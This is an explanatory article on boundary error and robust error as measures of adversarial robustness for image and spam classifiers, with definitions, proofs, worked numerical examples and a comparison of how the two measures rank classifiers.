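# Boundary error and robust error as measures of adversarial robustness

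## Adversarial perturbations and the four kinds of test point

Boundary error and robust error measure how easily small, deliberate changes to a classifier's inputs can make it go wrong. A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as "frog" or "truck" for a photograph, or "spam" or "not spam" for an email. Researchers judge it on test points, which are inputs with known correct labels that were not used in its training. Robust error is the share of test points that the classifier gets wrong when an adversary may alter each input slightly. It includes the points that the classifier gets wrong even without alteration, which boundary error leaves out.

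### Small changes to an input

Classifiers are usually judged by their natural error, the share of unperturbed test points they get wrong. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that, contrary to expectation, a network with a low natural error can give different labels to two images that a person cannot tell apart. They started from photographs that the image network AlexNet labelled correctly and searched for very small changes to the pixel values that would produce a label of their choosing. The network labelled the altered pictures "ostrich", although they were hard to distinguish from the originals. The researchers named such inputs adversarial examples.

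Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes. In the same work, handwritten digits with so much random noise that a person could hardly read them still got the right label about half the time. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large, computed for a particular classifier, reduced its accuracy to zero. The best-known adversarial image is the panda in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet gives the photograph a different label after an adversarial change to the pixel values of about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

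In all these cases the adversary changes only the inputs to a trained classifier. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes this setting from poisoning, in which an adversary tampers with the training data. A defence against one does not necessarily help against the other.

The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the adversary may make to an input, measured in a stated norm. Without this limit, the adversary could replace the image of the frog with one of a truck. A norm is a rule for measuring the size of a list of numbers, in this case the changes to the pixel values. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change in the list. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary straight-line length.

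CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 whole numbers from 0 to 255. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the adversary change each number by up to 8, so a green value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. If the scale runs from 0 to 1, as it usually does in the code, the budget is about 0.031. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defences, uses this budget for CIFAR-10 and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for a separate ranking.

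The two budgets permit quite different pictures. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the adversary could change one number by half its range, or all the numbers by only about 2.3 steps each. Moving all 3,072 numbers by the full eight steps produces a change of ℓ2 length 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. A claim that a classifier withstands perturbations of size ε therefore means little unless the norm is specified.

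The leaderboard's budgets come from earlier literature, which aimed for budgets small enough that no permitted change would alter the true label. For example, a picture of a frog still shows a frog after its colour values shift by up to 8 steps out of 255. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that 8/255 is unrealistically strong, because even simple detectors pick out nearly all of the images altered by the benchmark's attack. This is a reason to doubt whether the benchmark resembles practice, but it doesn't undermine the two measures, since either can be computed at any budget.

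### Distance to the decision boundary

Whether a given budget is enough to change a label depends on where the input lies. A classifier with two classes typically computes a score and assigns one label if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. Its decision boundary is the set of inputs where the predicted label switches, which in this case are the inputs with a score of zero. A classifier with more classes computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) defines the boundary in this case as the set of inputs where the top two scores tie. The adversary can change a label within the budget if the boundary is no further from the input than ε, measured in the same norm as the budget.

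For a linear classifier there is an exact formula for that distance. The score is w·x: multiply each input value by a weight and add up the products. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, and to switch the label it has to cancel the whole of w·x. So one needs to know how far a perturbation of size 1 can push the score. That quantity is the dual norm of w, written ‖w‖\*, which *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) defines as the largest value of |w·δ| over all δ of norm at most 1. A budget of ε can then shift the score by at most ε‖w‖\*, and the adversary can flip the label if and only if ε‖w‖\* ≥ |w·x|, a condition that Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, state as a corollary. Dividing both sides by the dual norm gives

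distance from x to the boundary = |w·x| / ‖w‖\*

If the score includes a constant offset, the offset goes inside the absolute value with w·x.

The ℓ2 norm is its own dual. The dual of ℓ∞ is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the weights. This is because an ℓ∞ adversary does best by moving every input value by the full ε, up or down depending on the sign of its weight, which shifts the score by ε times the ℓ1 norm. For example, suppose two input values have weights 3 and 4, and the score is 2. The ℓ2 norm of the weights is 5, so the ℓ2 distance to the boundary is 2/5, or 0.4. Their ℓ1 norm is 7, so the ℓ∞ distance is 2/7, about 0.29, and lowering both values by that amount brings the score to zero. A budget of 0.3 is therefore enough for an ℓ∞ adversary to flip this point, but not for an ℓ2 adversary.

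Goodfellow and colleagues used this arithmetic to explain why imperceptible changes can have such large effects. The ℓ1 norm of the weights grows with the number of input values, while the ℓ∞ budget stays fixed. For a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 8/255, the adversary can shift the score by about 96 times the average size of a weight while changing each value by at most about 3 percent of its range. They tested their attack on a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6 percent on unaltered digits to 99 percent under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25, with pixel values from 0 to 1, though people can still read digits altered by that much. The attack is the exact worst case for a linear model, so nearly all the digits must have been within 0.25 of the boundary or already misclassified.

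A deep network has a curved boundary and no such formula. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) estimate the distance by treating the network as linear around the current input and taking the shortest step to the boundary of this approximation. They repeat this from each new position until the label changes. A shorter route may exist, so the estimate can be too large but never too small. Even so, for GoogLeNet on a large set of photographs, the average ℓ2 length of the perturbations was only about 0.19 percent of the image's.

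GoogLeNet mislabelled 31.3 percent of those photographs before any perturbation, and the average includes them. This is valid because the distance to the boundary depends on the input and the classifier, not on the true label. But when a perturbation changes the label from "whale" to "turtle", it creates an error if the photograph shows a whale and replaces one wrong label with another if it shows a ship.

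### Two questions, four groups

We can separate such cases by asking whether each test point's predicted label is correct and whether an adversary can change that label within the budget. The answers sort the points into four groups. The example below uses an invented set of 100 test points for one classifier at one budget. A point is "stable" if no permitted perturbation changes its predicted label and "changeable" if at least one does.

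| | Stable | Changeable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70 | 20 | 90 |
| Wrong | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 74 | 26 | 100 |

Natural error counts all the wrong points, whether stable or changeable, so it is 4 + 6 = 10 percent. Boundary error counts only the points that are correct and changeable, which make up 20 percent. Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos (2024), in *Robust optimization for adversarial learning with finite sample complexity guarantees*, describe these as points that the classifier gets right but that lie near the boundary, where a powerful adversary might change the prediction. Robust error counts every point for which some perturbation within the budget, including no perturbation, gives a wrong prediction. That covers all but the 70 correct and stable points, so robust error is 30 percent.

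With two classes, each point can be placed on a line by its distance to the boundary, positive if the classifier has it right and negative if it has it wrong. The 70 points lie above ε, the 20 between zero and ε, the 6 between −ε and zero, and the 4 below −ε. Natural error counts the points below zero, robust error those below ε, and boundary error those between zero and ε. Increasing ε widens the range that counts towards boundary error and leaves natural error at 10. When ε is zero, that range is empty and robust error equals natural error, as Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) point out in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*.

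Researchers who train robust networks sort their data in a similar way. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) separate the CIFAR-10 training images that their network misclassifies from those it classifies correctly, then divide the correct ones by whether an attack with a tenth of the usual perturbation size of 8/255 succeeds. They leave the misclassified images in one group, which may well be enough for training. Dividing the misclassified points also matters for measurement, because the classifier's sensitivity to input changes differs between those near the boundary and those far from it, but natural error and robust error count both the same way.

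Robust error includes the 10 wrong points even though the adversary has not perturbed them. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes minimising robust risk as requiring a model "to be correct on a whole neighborhood around each point", and that neighbourhood includes the point itself, because a perturbation of zero is within any budget. With two classes, the adversary's best choice for the 6 wrong and changeable points is to leave them alone, since changing the predicted label would make it correct. For the 4 wrong and stable points, the adversary's choice makes no difference, because no permitted perturbation changes the predicted label.

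A practical argument for counting this way is that someone who relies on the classifier wants correct labels in the presence of an adversary, and a label that was wrong anyway is no use to them. The drawback is that people read the figure as sensitivity to attack, but it includes those 4 points, which are insensitive to attack.

Definitions of an adversarial example differ in the literature, and they give different counts for the 100 test points. Szegedy and colleagues start with a correctly classified image and perturb it until the classifier gets it wrong, which can happen to 20 of the points. Zhang and colleagues require only that the input be imperceptibly similar to the original and that the classifier's output differ from the true label. Read literally, this definition includes unaltered inputs that are already misclassified, so the count is 30. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues look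 for any change in the predicted label, whether or not the original prediction was correct, which includes both changeable groups, or 26 points. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) studies this count as boundary susceptibility.

Most published comparisons use the 30 percent figure. Croce and colleagues report its complement, robust accuracy, which is the share of points that the classifier gets right under every permitted perturbation, or 70 percent in the example. Zhang and colleagues, however, explain the vulnerability of networks by the probability that an input is correctly classified but lies close to the boundary, which is 20 percent here. Vilucchio and colleagues use a restricted version of robust error and object that it does not separate labels that were wrong from the start from labels that the attack made wrong, so they add a boundary error to separate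 them. The question is whether to measure this classifier's vulnerability by the 20 points it loses to an adversary or by all 30, which include the 10 it gets wrong without one.

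## How robust error splits into natural error and boundary error

In the example with 100 test points, the natural error of 10 percent and the boundary error of 20 percent add up to the robust error of 30 percent. Robust error is the sum of these two errors for any classifier, any data and any budget. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced boundary error in 2019, stated this identity and based their analysis of the trade-off between accuracy and robustness on it. They took the definition of robust error from three papers from 2018.

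### The definitions

Zhang and colleagues work with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. The classifier computes a score f(x) for an input x and predicts the label with the same sign. The score multiplied by the true label y is therefore positive if the prediction is right and negative if it is wrong. For a data point (X, Y) drawn at random, the three errors are the probabilities below, where X′ can be any input within the budget ε of X, including X itself:

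natural error = Pr[ f(X)Y ≤ 0 ]

robust error = Pr[ f(X′)Y ≤ 0 for some X′ ]

boundary error = Pr[ f(X)Y > 0, and f(X)f(X′) ≤ 0 for some X′ ]

The formula for robust error compares the score after the perturbation with the true label. The formula for boundary error compares that score with the score before the perturbation, and counts the point only if the original prediction was right. Both errors are probabilities over all the data the classifier might meet, and the shares of test points in the previous section estimate them. The identity is also exact for those shares, because we can treat the test set as the distribution from which points are drawn.

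Zhang and colleagues count an input as close to the decision boundary if the score changes sign within the budget. For a continuous score, this is equivalent to having a point with a score of zero within the budget, because the score must pass through zero on a straight path between a positive and a negative point. Some scores jump from −1 to +1 and are never zero, but the sign-change definition still includes inputs that an adversary can push across the jump.

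With more than two classes there is no single sign to compare, so the definitions use the predicted label, written h(x) here. Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, give this form in a study of classifiers trained to have similar error rates across groups of people:

natural error = Pr[ h(X) ≠ Y ]

robust error = Pr[ h(X′) ≠ Y for some X′ ]

boundary error = Pr[ h(X) = Y, and h(X′) ≠ h(X) for some X′ ]

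### Why the parts add up

The proof takes one data point at a time. Suppose first that the classifier gets the point wrong without any perturbation. The point then adds to natural error. It also adds to robust error, because the adversary may leave the input unchanged. It can't add to boundary error, which requires a correct prediction on the unperturbed input.

Now suppose that the classifier gets the point right. The score f(x) then has the same sign as the label y, so a perturbed score disagrees with the label exactly when it disagrees with the original score. The point therefore adds to robust error if and only if it adds to boundary error. (With more than two classes, the same step follows from h(x) = y.) Every point that adds to robust error falls under exactly one of these two cases, and adding up the probabilities gives

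robust error = natural error + boundary error

*Internal Wasserstein Distance for Adversarial Attack and Defense* (2021) includes a short proof that covers only correctly classified points, both near the boundary and far from it. This is enough if the adversary may leave an input unchanged. The identity needs no other assumption about the adversary, so the choice of norm doesn't matter. It still holds in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024), which measures perturbations with a matrix that lets the adversary alter some features more than others. It also holds for the restricted measures in the 2025 paper by Vilucchio and colleagues, where the adversary may use only perturbations that leave the true labelling score unchanged, because a perturbation of zero meets that condition.

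The sum can fail if the adversary has to switch the predicted label wherever it can. Suppose an attack does this to the 100 test points, and the error rate is measured on the resulting inputs. With two classes, the 20 correct and changeable points become wrong, but the 6 wrong and changeable points become right. Adding the 4 points that stay wrong gives an error rate of 24 percent instead of 30. Subtracting the natural error of 10 percent then leaves 14 percent, but the true boundary error is 20 percent.

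Zhang and colleagues let the classifier predict +1 when the score is exactly zero, but the ≤ in their formulas makes a zero score an error whatever the true label. A positive input with a score of zero therefore gets the right label and still adds to natural error. An adversary who can bring a score down to zero, but no further, also counts as successful. This hardly affects the error values if almost no inputs lie exactly on the boundary or exactly ε away from it, which is usual for continuous data.

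The identity requires that no point be both right and wrong. If "right" meant f(X)Y ≥ 0 and "wrong" meant f(X)Y ≤ 0, we would count every point on the boundary twice. *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (Javanmard and Mehrabi, 2022) uses both of these inequalities, but for a classifier that outputs only −1 or +1, so the product is never zero and no point is counted twice.

### How the errors change with the budget

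Natural error stays fixed as the budget grows from zero. Boundary error never falls, because a larger budget permits every perturbation that a smaller one does. It can't exceed natural accuracy, the share of points that the classifier gets right without any perturbation. Robust error rises by the same amount as boundary error, to at most 100 percent, so the two curves have the same shape for a single classifier.

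Tanner and colleagues derive the whole curve for a linear classifier on Gaussian data, in the limit of many input values and many training points. Let b be the furthest that the adversary can push the score, in units of the score's standard deviation. This is proportional to the budget. In slightly simplified notation, their result is

boundary error = ∫₀ᵇ 2φ(t) Φ(at) dt

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is its cumulative distribution function. The variable t is the distance from the boundary, in the same units as b. The factor 2φ(t) is the density of inputs at that distance on either side of the boundary, and Φ(at) is the share of them that the classifier gets right. The constant a depends only on natural error and is larger for a more accurate classifier. The budget comes in only through the upper limit of the integral, so raising it adds points that lie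 further out and leaves the rest of the calculation unchanged.

For a classifier with a natural error of 10 percent, a is about 3.08 and the formula gives these values, in percent:

| Largest shift of the score (b) | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 29 | 39 |
| 1 | 10 | 58 | 68 |
| 2 | 10 | 85 | 95 |

Very close to the boundary, the classifier is right only about half the time, so only about half of the points that a tiny budget b brings within reach count toward boundary error. Farther out, the classifier is right on nearly all points, so nearly all of those that a larger budget brings within reach count. As b grows without limit, boundary error approaches the natural accuracy of 90 percent, and robust error approaches 100 percent.

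Zhang and colleagues show that, at least for some kinds of data, no boundary shape can keep the curve flat at first. They consider inputs whose values are drawn independently from the same symmetric distribution, from a class that includes the Gaussian, and classifiers that label half of all inputs positive. For small budgets, the share of inputs within ε of the boundary grows at least in proportion to ε, and a linear classifier on Gaussian data has the slowest growth. This share includes misclassified inputs, so it equals boundary error only for a classifier with no natural error.

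A classifier that gives every input the same label isn't covered by this result, because it doesn't label half of the inputs positive. It has no decision boundary, so its boundary error is zero at every budget.

### The striped example

Zhang and colleagues use such a constant classifier to show how much accuracy and robustness can differ. Their inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, an interval they divide into stripes as wide as the budget. With a budget of 0.1, there are ten stripes. Inputs from 0 to 0.1 are negative, those from 0.1 to 0.2 are positive, and the labels continue to alternate.

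They compare two classifiers on these data. The Bayes-optimal classifier predicts the more probable label for each input, which gives the lowest possible natural error. Here the input determines the label, so this classifier is always right. The other classifier always predicts "positive" and is right half the time.

| | Bayes-optimal classifier | Always-positive classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Natural error | 0 | 1/2 |
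| Boundary error | 1 | 0 |
| Robust error | 1 | 1/2 |

An adversary can make the Bayes-optimal classifier wrong on every input except the interval's two endpoints, which have probability zero, because no stripe is wider than the perturbation budget. For example, the classifier correctly labels the input 0.13 as positive, but the adversary can move that input to 0.09, where the prediction is negative. The always-positive classifier is wrong on the five negative stripes, but it ignores its input, so no perturbation can change its predictions. It therefore has lower boundary error and lower robust error than the Bayes-optimal classifier.

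No other classifier could have a robust error below 1/2 on these data. Each input in a negative stripe can be paired with the input 0.1 above it, such as 0.03 with 0.13. An adversary can move 0.03 to 0.13, so a classifier that withstands attacks on 0.03 must predict "negative" at 0.13, which is wrong because 0.13 is a positive input. Any classifier therefore fails on at least one input in each pair, and the pairs cover the whole interval.

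The argument works because robust error compares the prediction on the perturbed input with the label of the original input. When the input moves from 0.13 to 0.09, its true label changes to negative, so the Bayes-optimal classifier's correct prediction counts as an error. Budgets for images are supposed to be small enough that the true label doesn't change, so the example is more a warning about large budgets than a model of what happens to photographs.

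The result depends on the size of the budget. Suppose the stripes stay 0.1 wide and the budget grows from zero. The label switches at nine places inside the interval, and the adversary can push points across each one from either side, so the boundary error of the Bayes-optimal classifier is 18 times the budget, up to a budget of 0.05. Beyond that, the only points not yet counted are in the two end stripes, so the boundary error rises more slowly until it reaches 1 at a budget of 0.1. This classifier has no natural error, so its robust error equals its boundary error at every budget.

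The always-positive classifier has a robust error of 1/2 at every budget, so it beats the Bayes-optimal classifier on robust error only when the budget exceeds about 0.028. At a budget of 0.02, for instance, the Bayes-optimal classifier has the lower robust error, at 0.36. Its boundary error is also 0.36, while the always-positive classifier's is zero. The always-positive classifier has the lower boundary error at any budget above zero.

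Zhang and colleagues take the example as a reason to weight natural error and boundary error separately in training, which is the idea behind their method TRADES.

### Later names and a looser reading

Later papers kept the split but changed the names. Javanmard and Mehrabi define "boundary risk" as adversarial risk minus standard risk, and write it as the probability that a point is correctly classified and has a differently labelled input within the budget. This is a share of all points, which is 20 percent in the example with 100 test points. They describe it as the classifier's average vulnerability on points that it labels successfully, which could be read as a share of the correctly classified points. That share is the attack success rate, which is 20 out of 90 in the example, or about 22 percent.

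Tanner and colleagues went back to the name "boundary error". *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues, 2024) also went back to that name, and uses the split to study how a penalty on a model's weights affects each part. In each row below, the last quantity is the difference between the other two.

| Source | Without an adversary | With an adversary | Difference |
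|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | natural error | robust error | boundary error |
| *Internal Wasserstein Distance for Adversarial Attack and Defense* | expected classification error | robust classification error | classification boundary term |
| Javanmard and Mehrabi | standard risk | adversarial risk | boundary risk |
| Bertolace and colleagues | natural classification error | robust classification error | boundary classification error |
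| Tanner and colleagues | generalisation error | adversarial generalisation error | boundary error |
| Vilucchio and colleagues (2024) | generalisation error | robust generalisation error | boundary error |

The formulas behind these names agree, except in how they treat ties and which perturbations they permit. The descriptions in words are less reliable. Tran and colleagues describe boundary error as the probability that the model's predictions change on perturbed samples, but their formula also requires the original prediction to be correct. In their introduction, Zhang and colleagues describe it as the likelihood that inputs are close to the boundary, also omitting correctness. The 2024 paper by Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues gives both readings in one sentence, joined by "i.e.": a sample lies on or near the boundary, and it is classified correctly before the perturbation and incorrectly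 after it.

In the example with 100 test points, an adversary can change 26 predictions, of which 20 are correct. Boundary susceptibility is therefore 26 percent, while boundary error is 20 percent. Adding boundary susceptibility to natural error gives 36 percent instead of the robust error of 30 percent, because the 6 points that are both wrong and changeable count twice. The two quantities differ by at most the natural error, so the loose wording does little harm for a classifier that is almost always right. It could matter a good deal for a network like GoogLeNet, whose natural error is 31.3 percent.

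In one of their proofs, Zhang and colleagues also deliberately drop the condition that the input is classified correctly. They need an upper limit on boundary error, and the share of all inputs near the boundary is never smaller than that error. This share is also easier to use in training, because checking whether a prediction changes doesn't require the true label.

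## When the two measures rank classifiers differently

Robust error is the sum of natural error and boundary error, so a classifier with the higher boundary error can still have the lower robust error if it is accurate enough to make up the difference. Let f and g be two classifiers tested on the same data with the same budget. Then f has a lower robust error but a higher boundary error than g exactly when

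natural error of g − natural error of f > boundary error of f − boundary error of g > 0

The second inequality means that f has the higher boundary error. The first means that f's natural error is lower by more than its boundary error is higher, which is equivalent to f having the lower robust error.

If the two classifiers have equal natural error, the condition can't hold, and the measures agree. When the condition does hold, the classifier with lower robust error is always more accurate on unperturbed inputs. In the striped example, the measures disagree only at perturbation budgets below about 0.028.

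### A constant classifier against a trained one

Suppose a test set has ten classes of equal size, and a classifier labels every image "frog". It is right on a tenth of the images, and no perturbation can change its predictions. The table compares its error percentages with invented ones for a trained classifier.

| | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "frog" | 90 | 0 | 90 |
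| Trained classifier | 6 | 20 | 26 |

The trained classifier's natural error is 84 points lower than the useless classifier's, and its boundary error is 20 points higher, so the condition holds by a wide margin. The useless classifier has a boundary error of zero, so it ranks first on that measure.

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017) faced the same difficulty in defining robustness in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*. They start from the distance between an input and the closest input with a different predicted label. They point out that only a constant classifier would count as robust if this distance had to be at least r everywhere. They settle on the share of data points for which the distance is at least r and the prediction is correct, and call it astuteness. This is the same as robust accuracy, except for points at a distance of exactly r. It is 10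 percent for the "frog" classifier and 74 percent for the trained one. They argue that astuteness is the more appropriate measure for anyone who cares about both accuracy and robustness, and *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) defines the goal of robust classification as maximizing astuteness.

Reversals also occur between trained networks, not just with impractical classifiers like the "frog" classifier. One of the CIFAR-10 defences that Zhang and colleagues list has a natural accuracy of 27.07 percent. Its boundary error is lower than that of a defence with much higher natural accuracy, but its robust error is higher.

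### Linear classifiers on Gaussian data

A linear example shows how the reversal happens when the classifiers do use their inputs. The numbers below come from a new, unpublished calculation that uses Tanner and colleagues' integral for boundary error.

Let each input x be a vector of independent standard normal values. The true label is the sign of v = w·x, with no noise, and the classifier predicts the sign of u = ŵ·x. The weight vectors w and ŵ each have ℓ2 length 1, and ρ is the cosine of the angle between them. The classifier matches the true rule when ρ = 1 and does no better than chance when ρ = 0. The adversary has an ℓ2 budget b. Because ŵ has length 1, |u| is the distance from x to the decision boundary, measured either in ℓ2 or in standard deviations of the score u.

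Write s for the signed distance, which is |u| if the prediction is right and −|u| if it is wrong. To find its density, note that u is standard normal. Given u, the true score v is normal with mean ρu and variance 1 − ρ², so it is positive with probability Φ(au), where

a = ρ / √(1 − ρ²)

A point has a positive signed distance s if u = s and the true label is positive, or if u = −s and the true label is negative. Each case contributes φ(s)Φ(as), which gives

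density of s = 2φ(s)Φ(as)

The same formula holds for negative s. When ρ = 1, a is infinite, and Φ(as) is 1 for positive s and 0 for negative s. Integrating this density from 0 to b gives the boundary error, as before. The natural error has a simpler form:

natural error = arccos(ρ) / π

The true boundary and the classifier's boundary cross at an angle of arccos(ρ), and the classifier is wrong on inputs in the two wedges between them.

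The results below are percentages for a budget of b = 0.5. The last column, the attack success rate, is boundary error divided by natural accuracy.

| Cosine ρ | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 38.3 | 38.3 | 38.3 |
| 0.8 | 20.5 | 24.0 | 44.4 | 30.1 |
| 0 | 50 | 19.1 | 69.1 | 38.3 |

(The middle row doesn't add up exactly because of rounding.) Robust error ranks the true rule first and the uninformed classifier last, while boundary error reverses this ranking.

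The disagreement does not depend on the choice of 0.5. At any positive distance s, Φ(as) increases with a, so a classifier closer to the true rule has more correct points at every distance from its boundary. Boundary error counts the correct points between 0 and b, and robust accuracy counts those beyond b. Both increase with ρ, so a classifier with a higher ρ has higher boundary error but lower robust error. For these classifiers, with ρ between 0 and 1, the two measures therefore give opposite rankings at every budget above zero.

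The adversary can push the same share of inputs across the boundary in all three cases. The score u is standard normal whatever the weights are, so 38.3 percent of inputs always lie within 0.5 of the boundary. Before any attack, the classifier labels all of these inputs correctly when ρ = 1, about 63 percent of them when ρ = 0.8, and half when ρ = 0. The adversary can therefore turn fewer correct predictions into errors when the classifier is less accurate.

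The true rule's extra losses all come from inputs that the ρ = 0.8 classifier gets wrong even without an attack. On the 79.5 percent of inputs that both get right, the adversary can take 24.0 points from either of them, because swapping u and v leaves their joint distribution unchanged. On the other 20.5 percent, the true rule loses 14.3 points and keeps the remaining 6 or so under attack, which is its whole advantage in robust error. Boundary error counts the 14.3 points against the true rule, even though the ρ = 0.8 classifier is also wrong on those inputs, and ignores the 6 or so on which the true rule does better.

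### Dividing by natural accuracy

An obvious remedy is to count losses as a share of what the classifier had to lose:

attack success rate = boundary error / natural accuracy

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, use this version in a study of how image size affects vulnerability. They count only the correctly classified images, in order to separate the effect of the attack from errors that the network makes without one. Subtracting boundary error from natural accuracy leaves robust accuracy, so the formula can also be written the way they put it:

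robust accuracy = natural accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) prefer the attack success rate for a similar reason in *RobustBlack*. They test attacks on defended image classifiers with different natural accuracies, and object that robust accuracy depends on natural accuracy as much as on intrinsic robustness. Their objection holds because robust accuracy is the product of natural accuracy and the fraction of correctly classified inputs that withstand the attack, so reducing either factor by a tenth reduces robust accuracy by a tenth.

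But natural accuracy also affects the attack success rate. In the Gaussian example, dividing by natural accuracy raises the ρ = 0 classifier's score from 19.1 to 38.3 percent. This removes its unwarranted lead but only brings it level with the true rule, and the ρ = 0.8 classifier now beats both. The constant classifier still gets a perfect score, since the adversary can't make it misclassify any of the points it gets right.

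A classifier's errors can be concentrated near its boundary. The ρ = 0.8 classifier is wrong on about 37 percent of the inputs within 0.5 of its boundary and about 10 percent of those further out. Leaving out its errors therefore removes mostly inputs that an adversary could have reached, and the correctly classified inputs that remain are safer than average. With ρ = 0, errors are equally common at all distances, so the correctly classified inputs are a representative sample. With ρ = 1, there are no errors to leave out. The best and worst of the three classifiers therefore have the same attack success rate.

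Measuring the perturbation size needed to reach a fixed attack success rate has the same weakness. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues rank their networks by the smallest perturbation at which an attack reaches a 90 percent success rate. For the Gaussian classifiers, that perturbation has an ℓ2 size of about 1.64 for both the true rule and the classifier unrelated to it.

Another remedy is to test all the classifiers on the same points. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) partly does this by drawing the images for its comparison of 18 networks from a common set of 1,000. A stricter test would keep only the points that every classifier gets right. Natural error is then zero for all of them, so boundary error, robust error and attack success rate are equal and rank the classifiers the same way. On the points that the true rule and the ρ = 0.8 classifier both get right, all three measures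 are 30.1 percent for each classifier, so the true rule no longer looks more fragile. It doesn't look better either, because the test leaves out every input that only the true rule gets right. The set of points also changes whenever someone adds a classifier to the comparison.

Published attack success rates are not always comparable, because papers use different denominators. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) divides by the number of correctly classified points, as in the formula above, which gives about 22 percent in the example with 100 test points. Djilani and colleagues argue for using the rate to get around differences in natural accuracy, but their formula averages over all points and counts any change of prediction. Under that formula, an attack that changes every label it can would score 26 percent in the same example, and all three Gaussian classifiers would score 38.3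 percent. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* also divides by all points, but describes the rate as giving the same information as robust accuracy from the attacker's side, which would make it 30 percent in the example. The three versions agree for a classifier with no natural error and can differ for any other.

### What boundary error tells a designer

Boundary error measures only the harm that the adversary causes. Suppose a spam filter misses 6 of every 100 spam emails as originally written, and 26 after the senders reword them as best they can. Rewording accounts for 20 of those misses, so the boundary error is 20%. A designer choosing between collecting more training data and building a defence against rewording needs to know that number. The robust error of 26% isn't enough, because it would be the same if the filter missed 26 emails from the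 start and rewording added none.

The split also helps in judging a change to a classifier. If the filter's robust error falls from 26 to 22, the designer may have made it harder to attack, or may just have fixed four ordinary mistakes while senders can still get 20 emails through by rewording. Boundary error distinguishes the two cases because it falls only in the first. Tran and colleagues asked a similar question when they studied whether fairness constraints make classifiers easier to attack. They found that the constraints may bring inputs closer to the decision boundary, which calls for a different remedy than an increase in ordinary errors would.

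Used alone, though, boundary error can make a better classifier look worse. In the example with 100 test points, 6 points are both wrong and changeable. Suppose the designer corrects the classifier's labels for these points but leaves them as close to the boundary as before. Natural error falls from 10 to 4 percent, boundary error rises from 20 to 26 percent, and robust error stays at 30 percent. The attack success rate also rises, from about 22 to 27 percent. The new classifier is better without an adversary and no worse with one, yet both measures meant to isolate the adversary's effect have risen.

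### What robust error tells a user

Robust error measures how often the classifier will be wrong if an adversary attacks every input. Turning vulnerable correct points into errors does not lower it. If the 20 correct but changeable points in the example all became wrong, boundary error and attack success rate would fall to zero, but robust error would remain 30 percent because the classifier would give no more correct answers under attack than before.

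Robust error is also the right figure for a user who isn't worried about attackers. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give worst-case testing as one reason to evaluate robustness, because an adversary stands in for unusual conditions that random tests would probably miss. They note that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have less than a 0.1 percent chance of exposing the failure. Robust error is an upper limit on the error rate under any disturbance within the budget, whatever its cause. Boundary error isn't such a limit, because it leaves out the points that are misclassified before any disturbance.

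Most users face something between no attacks and attacks on everything. If an adversary attacks a randomly chosen share q of the inputs, then

error rate = natural error + q × boundary error

Boundary error is therefore the rate at which total error rises with q, and robust error is the total when q = 1. When the two measures disagree, the classifier with the lower robust error is the better choice. It also has the lower natural error, so it makes fewer errors at every q from 0 to 1. Its higher boundary error means that this advantage shrinks as attacks become more common.

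This holds at a fixed budget and for a user who counts all errors equally. The budget must also be too small to change the true labels, unlike the budget of 0.1 in the striped example.

Counting natural and boundary errors equally is reasonable for the spam filter, because a spam email does the same harm whether or not the sender had to reword it. It is less reasonable when an adversary can choose the most harmful wrong label and ordinary errors are mostly harmless. This is a realistic concern, because Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that forcing a particular wrong label takes only modestly more distortion than forcing any wrong label. A user in that position could give extra weight to boundary error. In the Gaussian example, with every input under attack, the ρ = 0.8 classifier becomes preferable to the true rule once an error caused by the adversary does more than about 1.4 times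 as much harm as an ordinary one. Even then, the user needs both natural error and boundary error to work out the total harm.

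## Measuring both errors on trained networks

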